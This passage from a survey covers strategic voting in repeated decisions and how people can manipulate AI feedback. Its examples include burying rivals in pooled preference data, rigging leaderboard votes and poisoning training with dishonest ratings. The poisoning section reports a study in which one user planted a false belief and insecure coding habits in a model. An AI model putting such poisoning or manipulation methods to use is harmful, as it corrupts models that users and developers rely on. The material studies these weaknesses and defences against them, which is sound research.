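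Lackner and colleagues prove that free-riding can leave a voter worse off under every Thiele rule that decides round by round, except the one that maximises total approvals. Free-riding is always safe under the leximin rule if the outcomes of all rounds are chosen together. Leximin maximises the wins of the worst-off voter, then those of the next worst-off, and so on.

A voter would therefore want to calculate the consequences first, but this is difficult in principle. For almost all the rules that choose every round together, even finding the winner of a single round is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known. Under round-by-round rules, the winners are easy to compute, but deciding whether any pattern of free-riding would benefit the voter is NP-complete for several of them, including the 1/(1 + past wins) rule. In the proof, each act of free-riding swaps the voter's results in the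 next two rounds and leaves the voter's total unchanged. Only one combination of acts may win the final round, and finding it is as hard as solving a large logic puzzle.

This protection is weaker than it sounds, because the proofs concern the hardest cases, and Lackner and colleagues concede that modern software solves many such problems. Under a round-by-round rule, anyone who knows all the ballots can also quickly check a single act of free-riding. The usual obstacle for a voter is not knowing how others will vote in future rounds.

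A voter could also risk free-riding without calculating anything. To measure the risk, Lackner and colleagues simulated 1,000 elections, each with 20 voters, 20 rounds and four options per round. Voters and options were random points in a square, and each voter approved the nearest option and any others nearly as close. When free-riding in one round changed a voter's total, it lowered that total in an average of 3.7 percent of cases under the 1/(1 + past wins) rule and 17.2 percent under round-by-round leximin.

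Lackner and colleagues call this risk considerable. That seems fair for leximin, but under the first rule, when free-riding changes a voter's total, the voter is about 26 times as likely to gain as to lose. Their simulations also show that voters can gain more from free-riding when a rule favours past losers more strongly. In a small group, the chance that others will notice may be a better deterrent, though Lackner and colleagues mention it only briefly.

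### Lies that pay in the worst case

Rules that protect the worst-off voter are especially easy to exploit. Elkind and colleagues consider rules that choose the outcomes of all rounds together to maximise the number of wins of the voter who wins least. Suppose three voters agree on an option in the first round and want three different things in the second. If they are honest, the shared favourite wins the first round and one voter gets their way in the second. If one of the other two pretends to want something else in the first round, the rule must keep the shared favourite and let this voter decide the second round, because only then does everyone win at least once according to their reported preferences. The voter who lied gets what they want in both rounds, so no deterministic rule of this kind is strategyproof.

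A weaker requirement is that a rule should not be *obviously* manipulable. A voter who doesn't know how others will vote might compare the best and worst outcomes that could follow from lying with those that could follow from voting honestly. A rule meets this requirement if no lie improves the best or the worst outcome. Some lies may still help against particular ballots, but to find them the voter would have to know or guess how others will vote.

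Elkind and colleagues prove that rules maximising the worst-off voter's wins can fail even this test. Their example has two voters, two rounds and two options, and voters may leave a round blank. Voter 1 likes both options in the first round and wants option a in the second. If voter 2 leaves the first round blank and asks for b in the second, the rule must choose b, because only b gives both voters a win. Voter 1 therefore wins only one round in the worst case when reporting honestly.

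But voter 1 could also leave the first round blank. If voter 2 can be satisfied in the first round or also accepts a in the second, the rule must choose a in the second. Otherwise, voter 2 has left the first round blank and asked for b, so the two ballots conflict and the tie-break decides. If the tie-break favours voter 1, voter 1 gets a in every case and also likes whatever wins the first round, so the lie raises their worst case from one win to two. If it favours voter 2, voter 2 can gain in the same way.

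The problem disappears if everyone must approve at least one option in every round and the rule breaks ties in favour of voters in a fixed order. A voter who hides their approval of one option must still approve another, and the other voters' ballots could be just as unhelpful to that one, so the worst case doesn't improve. The best case can't improve either, because an honest voter already wins every round if everyone else agrees with them. But the earlier lie by one of three voters still works, since all three approve something in both rounds. Banning blank ballots therefore protects the rule against voters who know nothing about each other's preferences, but may not protect it against voters who know a lot about them, such as friends who have already shared 20 meals.

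### Honest for one round at a time

Voters may care mainly about the current decision, or know too little about later ones to plan. *Online Temporal Voting* (Borodin and Lueger, 2026) therefore defines a rule as online strategyproof if no voter can get a better result in the current round by misreporting, given everything that has happened so far.

Many rules that compensate past losers pass this test, including every rule that weights voters by past results and picks the option with the most weighted approvals. The Method of Equal Shares, which gives each voter a budget to help pay for decisions they approve, also passes. So does Perpetual Phragmén, which spreads the burden of each decision among its supporters and favours groups that have carried less. Under all these rules, removing a losing option from a ballot never changes the winner, so adding an option either makes that option win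 or leaves the winner unchanged. If a voter dislikes the option that wins when they vote honestly, misreporting can therefore only replace it with another option they dislike.

Voters can gain by misreporting across rounds under all of these rules. Under Equal Shares, a voter can free-ride by letting others pay for decisions they all want. Borodin and Lueger describe three voters who start with a budget of 1 each and face four decisions costing 3/4 each. They agree on the first three, and each pays 1/4 every time. They all want different things in the fourth, but each has only 1/4 left, so nobody can afford a decision. If the third voter had pretended to disagree in rounds 2 and 3, the other two would have paid for those rounds, and the third voter would have had the 3/4 needed to buy the fourth decision.

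The third voter loses nothing by pretending, because their preferred option wins rounds 2 and 3 anyway. Online strategyproofness guarantees only that a lie brings no immediate gain, but the gain from free-riding comes in later rounds. Even without detailed knowledge of the future, a voter has a reason to free-ride if they are confident that the current favourite will win and expect some disagreement later. Online strategyproofness therefore protects a rule much better against voters who don't care about later rounds than against voters who care but can't predict them.

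### What one dishonest voter costs a group

Guarantees for minorities usually depend on how often a group's members agree, and their ballots are the only evidence of this. A member who free-rides may therefore make the whole group look less united than it is. Borodin and Lueger call the resulting loss of representation the price of manipulability.

They consider two guarantees. Suppose there are n voters, and a group of g of them agree on at least one option in each of ℓ rounds. *Justified representation* requires that, if ℓg/n is at least 1, someone in the group approves the winner in at least one round. *Proportional justified representation* requires that someone in the group approves the winner in at least ℓg/n rounds, rounded down. If four out of ten voters agree in all 100 rounds, the first guarantee entitles them to at least one such round, and the second to at least 40.

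The first guarantee still holds when one voter misreports. If that voter is outside the group, the group's ballots haven't changed, so the guarantee still applies to them. If the voter belongs to the group, they had a reason to misreport only if it gained them at least one round, which is all the guarantee promises.

The second guarantee can shrink a great deal. If one of the four voters submits ballots that no longer match the others', the rule guarantees the remaining three only 30 rounds. This possible loss of ten rounds grows in proportion to the length of the series. If more members lie, an honest member still counts as a group of one and is guaranteed ten rounds. These figures describe the worst case, not what usually happens. Borodin and Lueger have not found a rule whose results fall that far, and they leave the case of several strategic voters who respond to each other for future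 work.

Temporal Serial Dictator, a much cruder rule, avoids the problem entirely. Voters take turns, and in each round the rule picks an option approved by the voter whose turn it is. Like random dictatorship, this is strategyproof, because a voter's ballot affects the result only when it alone decides it. In 100 rounds, each of the ten voters gets ten turns, so a group of four gets at least 40 rounds. If the number of rounds isn't a multiple of ten, the group may fall short of its proportional share, but never by more than four rounds, however long the series lasts.

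The rule can fail badly in a short series. With only two rounds, a group that makes up more than half the electorate may get neither turn. The rule can also waste a round on something that only one of ten voters likes. Since the turns are known in advance, whoever sets the agenda can save important issues for a friendly voter's turn. Borodin and Lueger suspect that no strategyproof rule can guarantee exact proportionality in every series. A similar impossibility theorem exists for electing committees, but nobody has proved one for temporal voting.

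### A fixed budget of claims

A long series of decisions can also make voters more honest. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) proposes asking people how strongly they feel about each decision, but limiting how often they can give each answer.

In their example, two people must choose between a and b. Each is equally likely to favour a strongly, a mildly, b mildly or b strongly. A strong preference is worth 2 points and a mild one 1. Ideally, when the two disagree, the person who cares more would get their way. But with only one decision, both would always claim to feel strongly, so the best they can do is vote and toss a coin if they disagree. In a quarter of decisions, they disagree and one cares more, and the coin toss then gives the wrong result half the time.

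If 100 such decisions are linked and each person must give each of the four answers exactly 25 times, a strong claim used on one decision can't be used on another. Suppose someone wants b strongly on one decision and mildly on another, and the other person is equally likely to give any of the four answers. A strong claim for b succeeds with probability 7/8 and a mild one with probability 5/8. Answering honestly therefore earns an average of 2 × 7/8 + 1 × 5/8 = 2.375 points across the two decisions, while swapping the two answers would earn 2.125.

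The quotas force people to lie sometimes, because a person may feel strongly about more decisions than the quotas allow. The share of decisions on which people must lie shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of linked decisions, so quadrupling K halves it. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that, as K grows, people come arbitrarily close to the average satisfaction they would get if everyone's preferences were known. Someone who lies as rarely as the quotas permit achieves this whatever the others do. *A note on linked bargaining* later described a variant for two bargainers in which the remaining inefficiency falls exponentially.

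With three or more people, a group could coordinate its answers against someone else. The mechanism therefore checks whether the group's answers depend suspiciously on that person's. If they do, it replaces the group's answers with random ones that meet the quotas. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that the most any member of a group can gain by colluding shrinks toward zero as the series gets longer.

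The original theorem also claimed that people would tell no more lies than the quotas forced on them. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, found a counterexample with three decisions. One person wants a, a and b, in that order, but must ask for a, b and c once each. Asking for a, c and b takes only one lie. But if this person strongly dislikes getting c when they want a, they may prefer to ask for a, b and c, which takes two. Ball and colleagues show that the number of lies is at most the unavoidable number multiplied by one less than the number of possible preferences. The share of lies still approaches zero as K grows, so the main result holds.

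### When the budget works

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Each decision is a fresh copy of the same problem, and people's preferences are independent across decisions and across people.
- The designer knows how often each person is likely to hold each preference, and sets that person's quotas accordingly.
- A person's total satisfaction is the sum of their satisfaction with the separate decisions.
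- The target rule is efficient, meaning that no other rule would make someone better off on average without making someone else worse off.

The designer most needs to know the distribution of a person's preferences when those preferences are unusual. Someone who strongly favours b every time needs a quota of 100 strong claims for b. If the designer gives everyone the quotas from the example, this person must ask for a in half of the decisions. The designer can't ask people which quotas they need, because they could then claim to feel strongly about everything without giving anything up.

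If people can predict each other's preferences, they can again gain by free-riding. Suppose the person who wants b on two decisions knows that the other person also wants b on the first. Then b will win the first decision even with a mild claim, so the strong claim is better used on the second. Swapping the two claims raises the person's score from 2.625 points to 2.875. The person understates their support for a sure winner to have more influence elsewhere, just as under the rules that compensate past losers.

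The decisions can also happen one after another. People then use up their claims as they go, and someone who has made all their strong claims for b can't make another. In this version, the guarantee requires a long series of decisions and people who value later decisions almost as much as the current one. Someone who expects to leave after ten of the 100 decisions isn't constrained by a budget of 25 strong claims for b, because they could make one in every decision before they leave.

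## Can people steer an AI system by misreporting their feedback?

People can gain by misreporting their preferences in ordinary pooled feedback. A reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks outputs by Borda score, and under the Borda count a voter can help a favourite by ranking its strongest rival dishonestly low. People cannot free-ride, however, because ordinary pooled feedback compensates nobody for past losses.

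### Burying a rival

Take the 21 voters from the first section, with β at 5. Six of them rank the four outputs C, B, D, A. Suppose some of the six always mark A and D as better than B, as if their ranking were C, D, A, B.

| Who misreports | Borda points for A, B, C, D | What the model produces |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 24, 44, 38, 20 | B 83%, C 17% |
| One supporter of C | 25, 42, 38, 21 | B 73%, C 26%, A 1% |
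| All six supporters of C | 30, 32, 38, 26 | C 70%, B 16%, A 10%, D 4% |
| Those six and the seven supporters of B | 37, 32, 31, 26 | A 62%, B 19%, C 15%, D 4% |

In the last row, B's supporters retaliate by ranking C last. Each camp has now ranked the other's favourite below A, so the model mostly produces A, the output that 13 of the 21 voters like least.

Burying B lowers B's score without raising C's, which stays at 38 until B's supporters retaliate. Whether the lie helps the voter therefore depends on how strongly training favours the top score. Suppose a supporter of C values C at 3, B at 2, D at 1 and A at 0. With β at 5, misreporting alone raises this voter's average from 2.16 to 2.23. With β at 1, it lowers the average from 1.89 to 1.85, because most of what B loses goes to A and D. Stronger training therefore creates a stronger incentive to lie. A moving anchor also strengthens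 that incentive over time. If the compared pairs stay the same, a lie that lowers the voter's average in a single round with β at 1 raises it when repeated for ten rounds.

One person's influence shrinks quickly as the pool grows. Among 21 voters, a single lie moved C's share by 9 percentage points. Among 21,000 voters with the same mix of opinions, it moves C's share by less than a hundredth of a point, which is hardly worth the trouble even for someone who knows how the developer combines the answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic once they understand the aggregation rule, but most people don't know the rule. A paid annotator may also never use the finished model, and so have little reason to steer it.

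An organised group's effect, by contrast, depends on its share of the pool, not on the pool's size. C overtakes B as soon as more than half of C's supporters bury B, whether that means four people or 3,001. The members don't all have to understand the Borda count, because one person can work out which rival to mark down and tell the others.

### What honesty costs in the worst case

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues studied methods that estimate each person's preferences separately before combining them. In their model, k people each compare n pairs of outputs. A person's value for an output is a weighted sum of its known features, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. A person who misreports makes choices as if they had different weights. The developer wants the policy with the highest average value.

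If a developer chooses the output with the highest average value, people can gain by misreporting their preferences. For example, output a scores 1/2 on each of two features, and output b scores 3/4 on the first and 0 on the second. Person 1 cares only about the first feature and person 2 only about the second, so a is worth 1 in total and b is worth 3/4. If person 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, a appears to be worth only 1/2 in total, while b still appears to be worth 3/4. The developer then chooses b, which raises person 1's value from 1/2 to 3/4 and lowers person 2's from 1/2 to 0.

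Choosing whatever is best for the worst-off person doesn't help. Suppose person 2 now gives both features a weight of 1/2. Output a is worth 1/2 to each person, while b is worth 3/4 to person 1 and 3/8 to person 2, so the developer should choose a. If person 1 tells the same lie, they appear to get nothing from a, and the developer switches to b.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that a single liar among k people can reduce the average value to almost nothing. Their proof relies on a case where each honest person's preference is only 1/(k − 1) as strong as the strongest the method allows, and the liar claims the strongest. Strength is inferred from how consistently a person answers comparisons, so the liar only has to answer much more consistently than an honest person would. Capping how strongly a preference can count would limit the damage. The pooled Borda count already has such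 a cap, because nobody can contribute more than their share of the comparisons.

A strategyproof training method, meaning one that completely removes the incentive to misreport, can guarantee at most 1/k of the best achievable total value when k people give feedback. The proof turns such a method into a strategyproof voting rule, which is possible because the policy in the model has no anchor and picks the best output. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the method must then follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed outputs. Suppose there are ten people and the method follows person 1, who values one output at 1 and another at almost 1. The other nine value the second output at 1 and the first at almost nothing. The method picks the first output, for a total value of about 1, when the second would have given nearly 10.

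Randomising does not remove this limit. If ten people have ten different favourites but share a near-perfect second choice, picking a person at random and choosing their favourite never selects that second choice.

### A learner built on medians

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem to models that can adjust each feature independently. Such a model can, for example, shorten its answers without becoming less polite. Their learner estimates each person's weights and takes the median weight for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it then chooses the policy whose value is highest in the worst case consistent with the data.

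Suppose five people's weights on brevity are −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. The mean is 0.6 and the median is 1, so a model that follows either will give short answers. If the person at −2 claims −20 instead, the mean drops to −3 and a model that follows it becomes long-winded, but the median is still 1. A person on the losing side can't move the median towards them by exaggerating, and pretending to hold the opposite view can only help the other side. The independence assumption matters because it lets each feature be settled separately. Without it, someone could give way on one feature to gain on another.

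With a limited number of comparisons, an honest person's estimated weight can have the wrong sign, so a small incentive to lie remains. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the possible gain from lying is at most proportional to κ√(d/n), where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per person, and κ measures how well those comparisons cover everything the model might do. Quadrupling the comparisons per person halves this bound.

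Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on the learner's loss compared with the best policy has two parts. The first is proportional to √(d/k) and shrinks as the number of people, k, grows. The second is proportional to k√(d/n), so it grows with k unless each person makes more comparisons, n. With ten times as many people, each must make a hundred times as many comparisons to keep the second part constant. This part remains even if everyone has identical preferences, so the method appears to require a lot of work from each person when the public is large, although the real loss may be well below the bound.

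The first part of the bound also depends on the median being close to the mean. The proof assumes this follows from having many people, but it is true only if opinions are spread fairly evenly around the average. If 60 people have a weight of 1 and 40 have a weight of −3, the median is 1 and the mean is −0.6, and adding more people in the same proportions changes neither. The learner then follows a mild majority against a minority that cares much more. The median is hard to manipulate because it ignores how strongly people say they feel, even when they are telling the truth.

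### When pooled feedback is already safe

Wojtowicz and colleagues are more optimistic about ordinary pooled training. Their result holds if the finished model faces the same mix of two-way choices as the people who gave feedback, those people always pick the answer they prefer, and everyone's values are weighted sums of known features. On average, the model then serves each person exactly as well as if it settled each choice by asking a randomly chosen feedback giver, so nobody can gain by misreporting their feedback.

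The example with 21 voters differs because the model there chose among four outputs and strongly favoured the one with the top score. If it only chose between two outputs drawn at random, burying B would leave C's average win rate unchanged. The liar would get B less often and A and D more often, which is worse by their own ranking. The incentive to bury a rival arises when training strongly favours the top-scoring output.

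Like the honesty theorem in *The Alignment Game*, this guarantee holds only for the process as modelled. In practice, developers generally push models towards high scores, and users ask about things that nobody compared. Real people are also inconsistent, though Wojtowicz and colleagues bound the effect of this inconsistency.

Following a random person also lowers total welfare, in the worst case to an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total. As with the median, this happens when a majority mildly opposes something that a few people badly need. The loss was limited in the four sets of real choices that Wojtowicz and colleagues examined, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers.

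### Weighting people by their record

None of these methods uses the fact that developers collect feedback repeatedly. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, designed one that does. In each round, perhaps weekly, every feedback giver reports a probability that one answer is better than another. The system averages the reports, giving some people more weight than others, and trains the model on the result. Later it learns which answer really was better and updates each person's weight:

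new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

The error is the gap between the reported probability and the truth, which is 1 or 0, and α sets how quickly weights change. People want to maximize their total weight over all rounds. Suppose someone is 70 percent sure that the first answer is better. If they report 0.7, their expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If they report 1, it is 0.30. Reporting honestly therefore loses them the least weight on average, whatever they believe.

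Whether people can gain by misreporting depends on the exact form of the weight update. The Hedge algorithm multiplies weights by an exponential of the error, and Hao and Duan (2026) show in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* that a person with a strong belief can then gain by exaggerating it.

Hao and Duan measure performance by regret, the system's total squared error minus that of the most accurate person. With N people and T rounds, their method's regret is at most 3√(T ln N / 2). For 100 people, this limit is about 46 after 100 rounds and 455 after 10,000, so the limit on average regret per round falls from 0.46 to 0.05. In the 2024 paper, the regret of plain averaging and of the median grows in proportion to T, so their regret per round never approaches zero. The 2026 paper proves the same for a common crowdsourcing method that infers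 each person's reliability from how well they agree with the others. Under that method, people can get more weight by reporting what they expect the majority to report.

The two research teams reach opposite conclusions about medians because they assume people have different motives. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that people care what the AI does, in which case a median discourages exaggeration. Hao and Duan (2024) assume that people want the system to choose their own report, so they all try to guess where the median will be.

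The square-root guarantee takes many rounds to become useful. A system that answered 50 percent to everything would have at most 0.25 regret per round. With 100 people, Hao and Duan's bound doesn't fall below that until about 330 rounds, or more than six years of weekly updates. The method may do much better than its bound, and it clearly beat averaging and the median in their simulations. But those simulations drew both the preferences and the truth at random, so they are weak evidence of how the method would perform with real feedback givers.

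### No answer key for values

The larger problem is that the method requires finding out who was right. The 2024 paper assumes that customers' experience reveals this after each release. The 2026 paper focuses on questions with factual answers, such as whether a road was congested, which can later be checked using sensors in the pavement. Hao and Duan acknowledge that such checks are unavailable in general crowdsourcing, such as tasks on Mechanical Turk.

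When people disagree about values, there is nothing to check their reports against. A developer could treat customers' choices as the truth, but the weights would then reward predicting those choices. Suppose 60 percent of customers prefer A to B and 40 percent prefer B. Someone who always reports a preference for B has an expected squared error of 0.6, against 0.4 for someone who always reports A. With α at 0.11, the value that suits 100 people and 330 rounds, the B supporter's weight falls to 31 percent of the A supporter's after 50 rounds, even though neither was wrong about anything. Both would have kept more weight by reporting 0.6, which forecasts what customers like but reveals nothing about their own preferences.

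Economists have designed payment schemes for answers that nobody can check. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* mentions peer prediction, which compares each person's answers with other people's and can make truthful subjective answers pay best. This suits annotators who are careless or want to earn more for less effort. But someone who wants to change the model's behaviour may be willing to give up a small payment to do it.

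### Small numbers of votes on public leaderboards

The best evidence on how much strategic votes can change results comes from leaderboards that rank finished AI models. On Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, visitors see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to estimate a Bradley–Terry score for each model, just as a reward model does for each output. A high rank attracts customers and investors, which gives developers a motive to cheat.

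Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, ran simulations based on about 1.7 million real votes and found that a few hundred dishonest votes could raise a model's rank. Under ideal conditions for the cheater, 20,000 dishonest votes, or about 1.2 percent of the total, raised the tested models by around ten places. Votes between two other models also changed the target model's rank, for the same reason that burying B helped C. Adding 100,000 honest votes at the same time reduced the gain by only about one place.

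Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) make the connection to the Borda count explicit in *Leaderboard Hacking*. In a dataset of about 100,000 votes on 55 models, strategic votes amounting to a tenth of the total moved some models up by as many as 20 places, while gains of two or three places took less than 2 percent. The number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. LMArena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, so 2 percent would be around 100,000. That many would be harder to arrange, but a company with a lot of money at stake could do it.

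Fleisig and colleagues found that people can raise a model's ranking by up to 15 places while voting honestly, if they concentrate on topics where it does well. Adding irrelevant models to the list can have a similar effect, and combining the two methods moved one model by 45 places.

Defences help only partly. Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that contradicted the models' past records. The strictest filter they tested still left a gain of six or seven places, and such filters also remove honest votes for an underrated model. Fleisig and colleagues instead borrow the voting rule of the Pacific island country of Nauru, which gives a voter's first choice 1 point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. Political scientists have documented successful strategic voting in Kiribati, which has used the ordinary Borda count for some elections, but the same tactics seem far less effective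 in Nauru. In the example with 21 voters, all six supporters of C would have to bury B for C to come out ahead under Nauru's rule, instead of four. On the leaderboard data, a similar weighting cut the largest gain from adding irrelevant models from 15 places to 8, though the average gain rose slightly.

Neither team tried to change a live ranking, for ethical reasons. A cheater on a live site also has to work out which anonymous models they are judging. The results show how sensitive the scoring is to dishonest votes, but not how often people have cast them.

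### When ratings enter training

Unlike leaderboard votes, which change a model's rank, ratings used in training can change the model itself. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested what one dishonest user could do with only prompts and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. They trained a small open model on 2,000 ratings, a tenth of them from this user, who wanted the model to treat an invented animal as real. In multiple-choice tests, the share of answers that did so rose from 5 percent to as much as 65 percent. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a routine check of its abilities would not have revealed the problem.

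The size of the pool gave little protection. In a test with false financial news, training on 100 dishonest ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the share of times the model chose the false story from 34 to 73 percent. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the ordinary ratings fail to cancel the dishonest ones because they concern other subjects. The 21,000 voters in the earlier example all compared the same four outputs, so thousands of honest answers counted against each liar's, but on an obscure subject one user may supply all the feedback.

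The effect was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. For the invented animal and the false news, open-ended answers hardly changed at ordinary volumes of feedback. Even in a preliminary test where half of 10,000 ratings were dishonest, only 16 percent of open-ended answers repeated the falsehood. Insecure programming habits were easier to instil, perhaps because the model had already learned them, and appeared in 60 percent of its solutions. The effect was also smaller under direct preference optimization, at 11 percent in multiple-choice tests and 5 percent in open-ended ones. Because commercial developers may have filters that these experiments lacked, the results don't show that one user can change a leading model this way, but they are a reason to check rare subjects closely.

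### What more rounds give each side

After each release, a group can see whether its campaign worked and adjust its answers before the next one. This benefits committed users more than paid annotators, who often work on short contracts and may have left before they see the result of their answers.

People who stay can also build a reputation and then exploit it. Hao and Duan's honesty theorem assumes that people want weight for its own sake. Someone who wants to change the model could answer factual questions accurately for years, then use the accumulated weight on the few questions they care about. With α at 0.11, it takes about six rounds of completely wrong answers to halve a person's weight. Misreporting in the last round has no penalty, just as a politician in a final term faces no further election.

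Repetition also helps the developer, who can repeat old questions to see whether people contradict themselves, look for accounts whose answers always favour the same side, and hold back ratings on subjects that few people have rated. If the developer restarts from the original model each round, it can also delete false comparisons and train again without them. A developer that always continues from the latest model cannot remove their effects as cleanly. Reusing old comparisons worked best in Wolf and colleagues' simulations, but it also keeps undetected false ones in the data.

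But an audit can't easily distinguish a liar from someone careless, undecided or unusual, and removing people changes the result. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing feedback data. For 18.6 percent of prompts, this reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. A developer that prefers one of the two verdicts could therefore get it by choosing how strictly to filter for consistency.

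The developer can also steer the result by choosing who judges what, even when everyone tells the truth. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, studied someone who makes these assignments knowing how people judged similar items in the past. Repeated feedback provides that history. In one experiment, 104 people each judged the safety of three chatbot replies. Assigning the replies to get more "unsafe" verdicts raised the share of new replies flagged by the trained model from 16 to 72 percent, even though everyone's workload, the number of judges per reply and the gender balance stayed the same. The effect varied a lot, and with a different selection of replies the share rose only from 0 to 5 percent.

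On a second task, rating hazards in road videos, Liu and colleagues could push the model's scores up or down by about 3.5 points out of 100. The gap between the raised and lowered scores narrowed when they assigned some of the items to judges in advance, using a public rule that ignored past judgments. An outside auditor could not have detected the steering in either task from participation figures alone, and so also needs the record of who judged which items.

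## How can a permanent minority get its share of repeated decisions?

Suppose 100 people vote on one issue after another, and the same 60 always want one option while the same 40 always want the other. Under majority voting, the 40 lose every vote, however many issues come up. Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2005), in *Minorities and Storable Votes*, point out that trading votes can't help them, because the 60 already win everything and would lose from any trade. Requiring a larger majority would only produce deadlock.

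A minority is much better off when its members change from issue to issue. If each issue splits the 100 people 60 to 40 at random, each person can expect to win 60 percent of the time. After 100 issues, nearly everyone has won between 50 and 70 times.

One person can lose every vote even when alliances change. Kozachinskiy, Shen and Steifer (2025), in *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting*, prove that this can happen under majority voting even if no two voters ever clash more than once. For example, suppose 21 voters use approval ballots in ten rounds with two options. Voter 1 always approves only a. In each round, a new pair of voters approves only b, and everyone else approves both. Option b wins all ten rounds by 20 approvals to 19.

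### Counting past wins

Lackner (2020), in *Perpetual Voting*, proposes rules that take account of who has won before. In the paper's opening example, five friends have dinner together every week. Three always want French food and two always want Indian. One of the rules is the one described earlier that weights each ballot by 1/(1 + past wins). With ties going to French, it produces these results:

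| Dinner | Score for French | Score for Indian | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 1 = 2 | French |
| 2 | 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 | 2 × 1 = 2 | Indian |
| 3 | 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 | 2 × 1/2 = 1 | French |
| 4 | 3 × 1/3 = 1 | 2 × 1/2 = 1 | French, on the tie-break |
| 5 | 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 | 2 × 1/2 = 1 | Indian |
| 6 | 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 | 2 × 1/3 = 0.67 | French |
| 7 | 3 × 1/5 = 0.6 | 2 × 1/3 = 0.67 | Indian |

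In every five dinners, French wins three times and Indian wins twice. The 40 voters in the opening example would likewise win two issues in every five. When preferences never change, the rule works like the D'Hondt method, which many countries use to divide parliamentary seats among parties.

Other ways of compensating losers can give them too much or too little. Lackner's Perpetual Equality rule gives priority to whoever has won least, so French and Indian food would alternate even if 99 people wanted French and one wanted Indian.

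A rule could instead add 1 to a voter's weight after each loss. With only two groups, this gives the right shares. But suppose two of four voters always want a, the third wants b and the fourth wants c. In the long run, the pair wins 60 percent of rounds instead of 50, and the other two voters win 20 percent each instead of 25. In a second paper, *Perpetual Voting*, Lackner and Maly (2021) prove that every rule that bases voters' weights only on their losses gives some electorates the wrong shares.

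Under Perpetual Consensus, another of Lackner's rules, every voter starts with a weight of 1. Each round, everyone gains 1, and the voters who backed the winning option lose a total equal to the number of voters, split equally among them. After the first dinner, each friend who wanted French food has 1 + 1 − 5/3 = 1/3, and the other two have 2 each. The next four dinners are Indian, French, Indian and French, after which everyone is back at 1.

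### What a fair rule should guarantee

Lackner introduced three tests for such rules, and Lackner and Maly studied which rules can pass them. One requires that groups win in proportion to their size when each voter supports the same single option every time. Another requires that unanimous decisions have no effect on later ones. Otherwise, whoever sets the agenda could add items that everyone supports to change the outcome of a disputed one.

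The 1/(1 + past wins) rule fails this second test. Suppose the five friends first have ten dinners that they all agree on, so everyone has a weight of 1/11 and one more win barely changes it. When they start to disagree, the two who want Indian food don't get it until the seventh disputed dinner. Without the ten earlier dinners, they would have got it at the second. Perpetual Consensus avoids this because everyone loses exactly as much weight as they gain in a unanimous round.

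The third test requires a limit on how many rounds in a row a voter can lose. A rule that only counts wins has no such limit. Suppose voter 1 accepts both options for 100 rounds, while voters 2 and 3 want different options and win 50 rounds each. The 1/(1 + past wins) rule penalises voter 1 for being easy to please, because it counts all 100 rounds as wins for voter 1. If voters 2 and 3 then agree and voter 1 wants something else, voter 1 loses about 150 rounds in a row. If the first phase lasts 200 rounds, the losing streak lasts about 300.

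| Rule | Proportional with fixed preferences | Ignores unanimous rounds | Limits losing streaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most approvals wins | No | Yes | No |
| 1/(1 + past wins) | Yes | No | No |
| Perpetual Reset (weight grows by 1 after a loss and returns to 1 after a win) | No | No | Yes |
| Voters take turns to decide | Yes | No | Yes |
| Perpetual Phragmén | Yes | No | Yes |
| Perpetual Consensus | Yes | Yes | Yes |

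A voter can still lose many rounds in a row. With n voters, the limit is 2n − 3 rounds under Perpetual Reset and 2n − 2 under Perpetual Phragmén, or 197 and 198 rounds for 100 voters. Taking turns gives the shortest possible limit, but Lackner and Maly prove that any rule with a limit this short must sometimes ignore all but one voter for arbitrarily many rounds.

Perpetual Consensus is the only rule in the table that passes all three tests, but it can give a group less than its proportional share rounded down when preferences are fixed and the series can be of any length. Under the same conditions, it never gives a group more than that share rounded up. The 1/(1 + past wins) rule and Perpetual Phragmén can give more than the share rounded up but never less than the share rounded down, so they are safer for a group worried about getting too little.

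### Can everyone avoid losing often?

Lackner shows that changing alliances can make even modest guarantees for individuals impossible. Suppose eight voters decide three issues between a and b, and each voter has a different combination of preferences. If the results are a, b, a, the voter who wants b, a, b loses all three times, even though half the voters want the same result as they do on each issue. Any other set of results makes a different voter lose all three times.

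Kozachinskiy and colleagues identify when a rule can keep everyone's losses low. They say that a set of voters is in conflict in a given round if no option pleases all of them. With k options, let C be the largest number of rounds in which the same set of at most k voters is in conflict. They prove that some rule can then keep each voter's losses over T rounds below

T^(1 − 1/k) · C^(1/k)

multiplied by a factor that depends only on the logarithms of C and the number of voters. With two options, the main term is √(TC). If no pair conflicts more than once in 10,000 rounds, it is 100.

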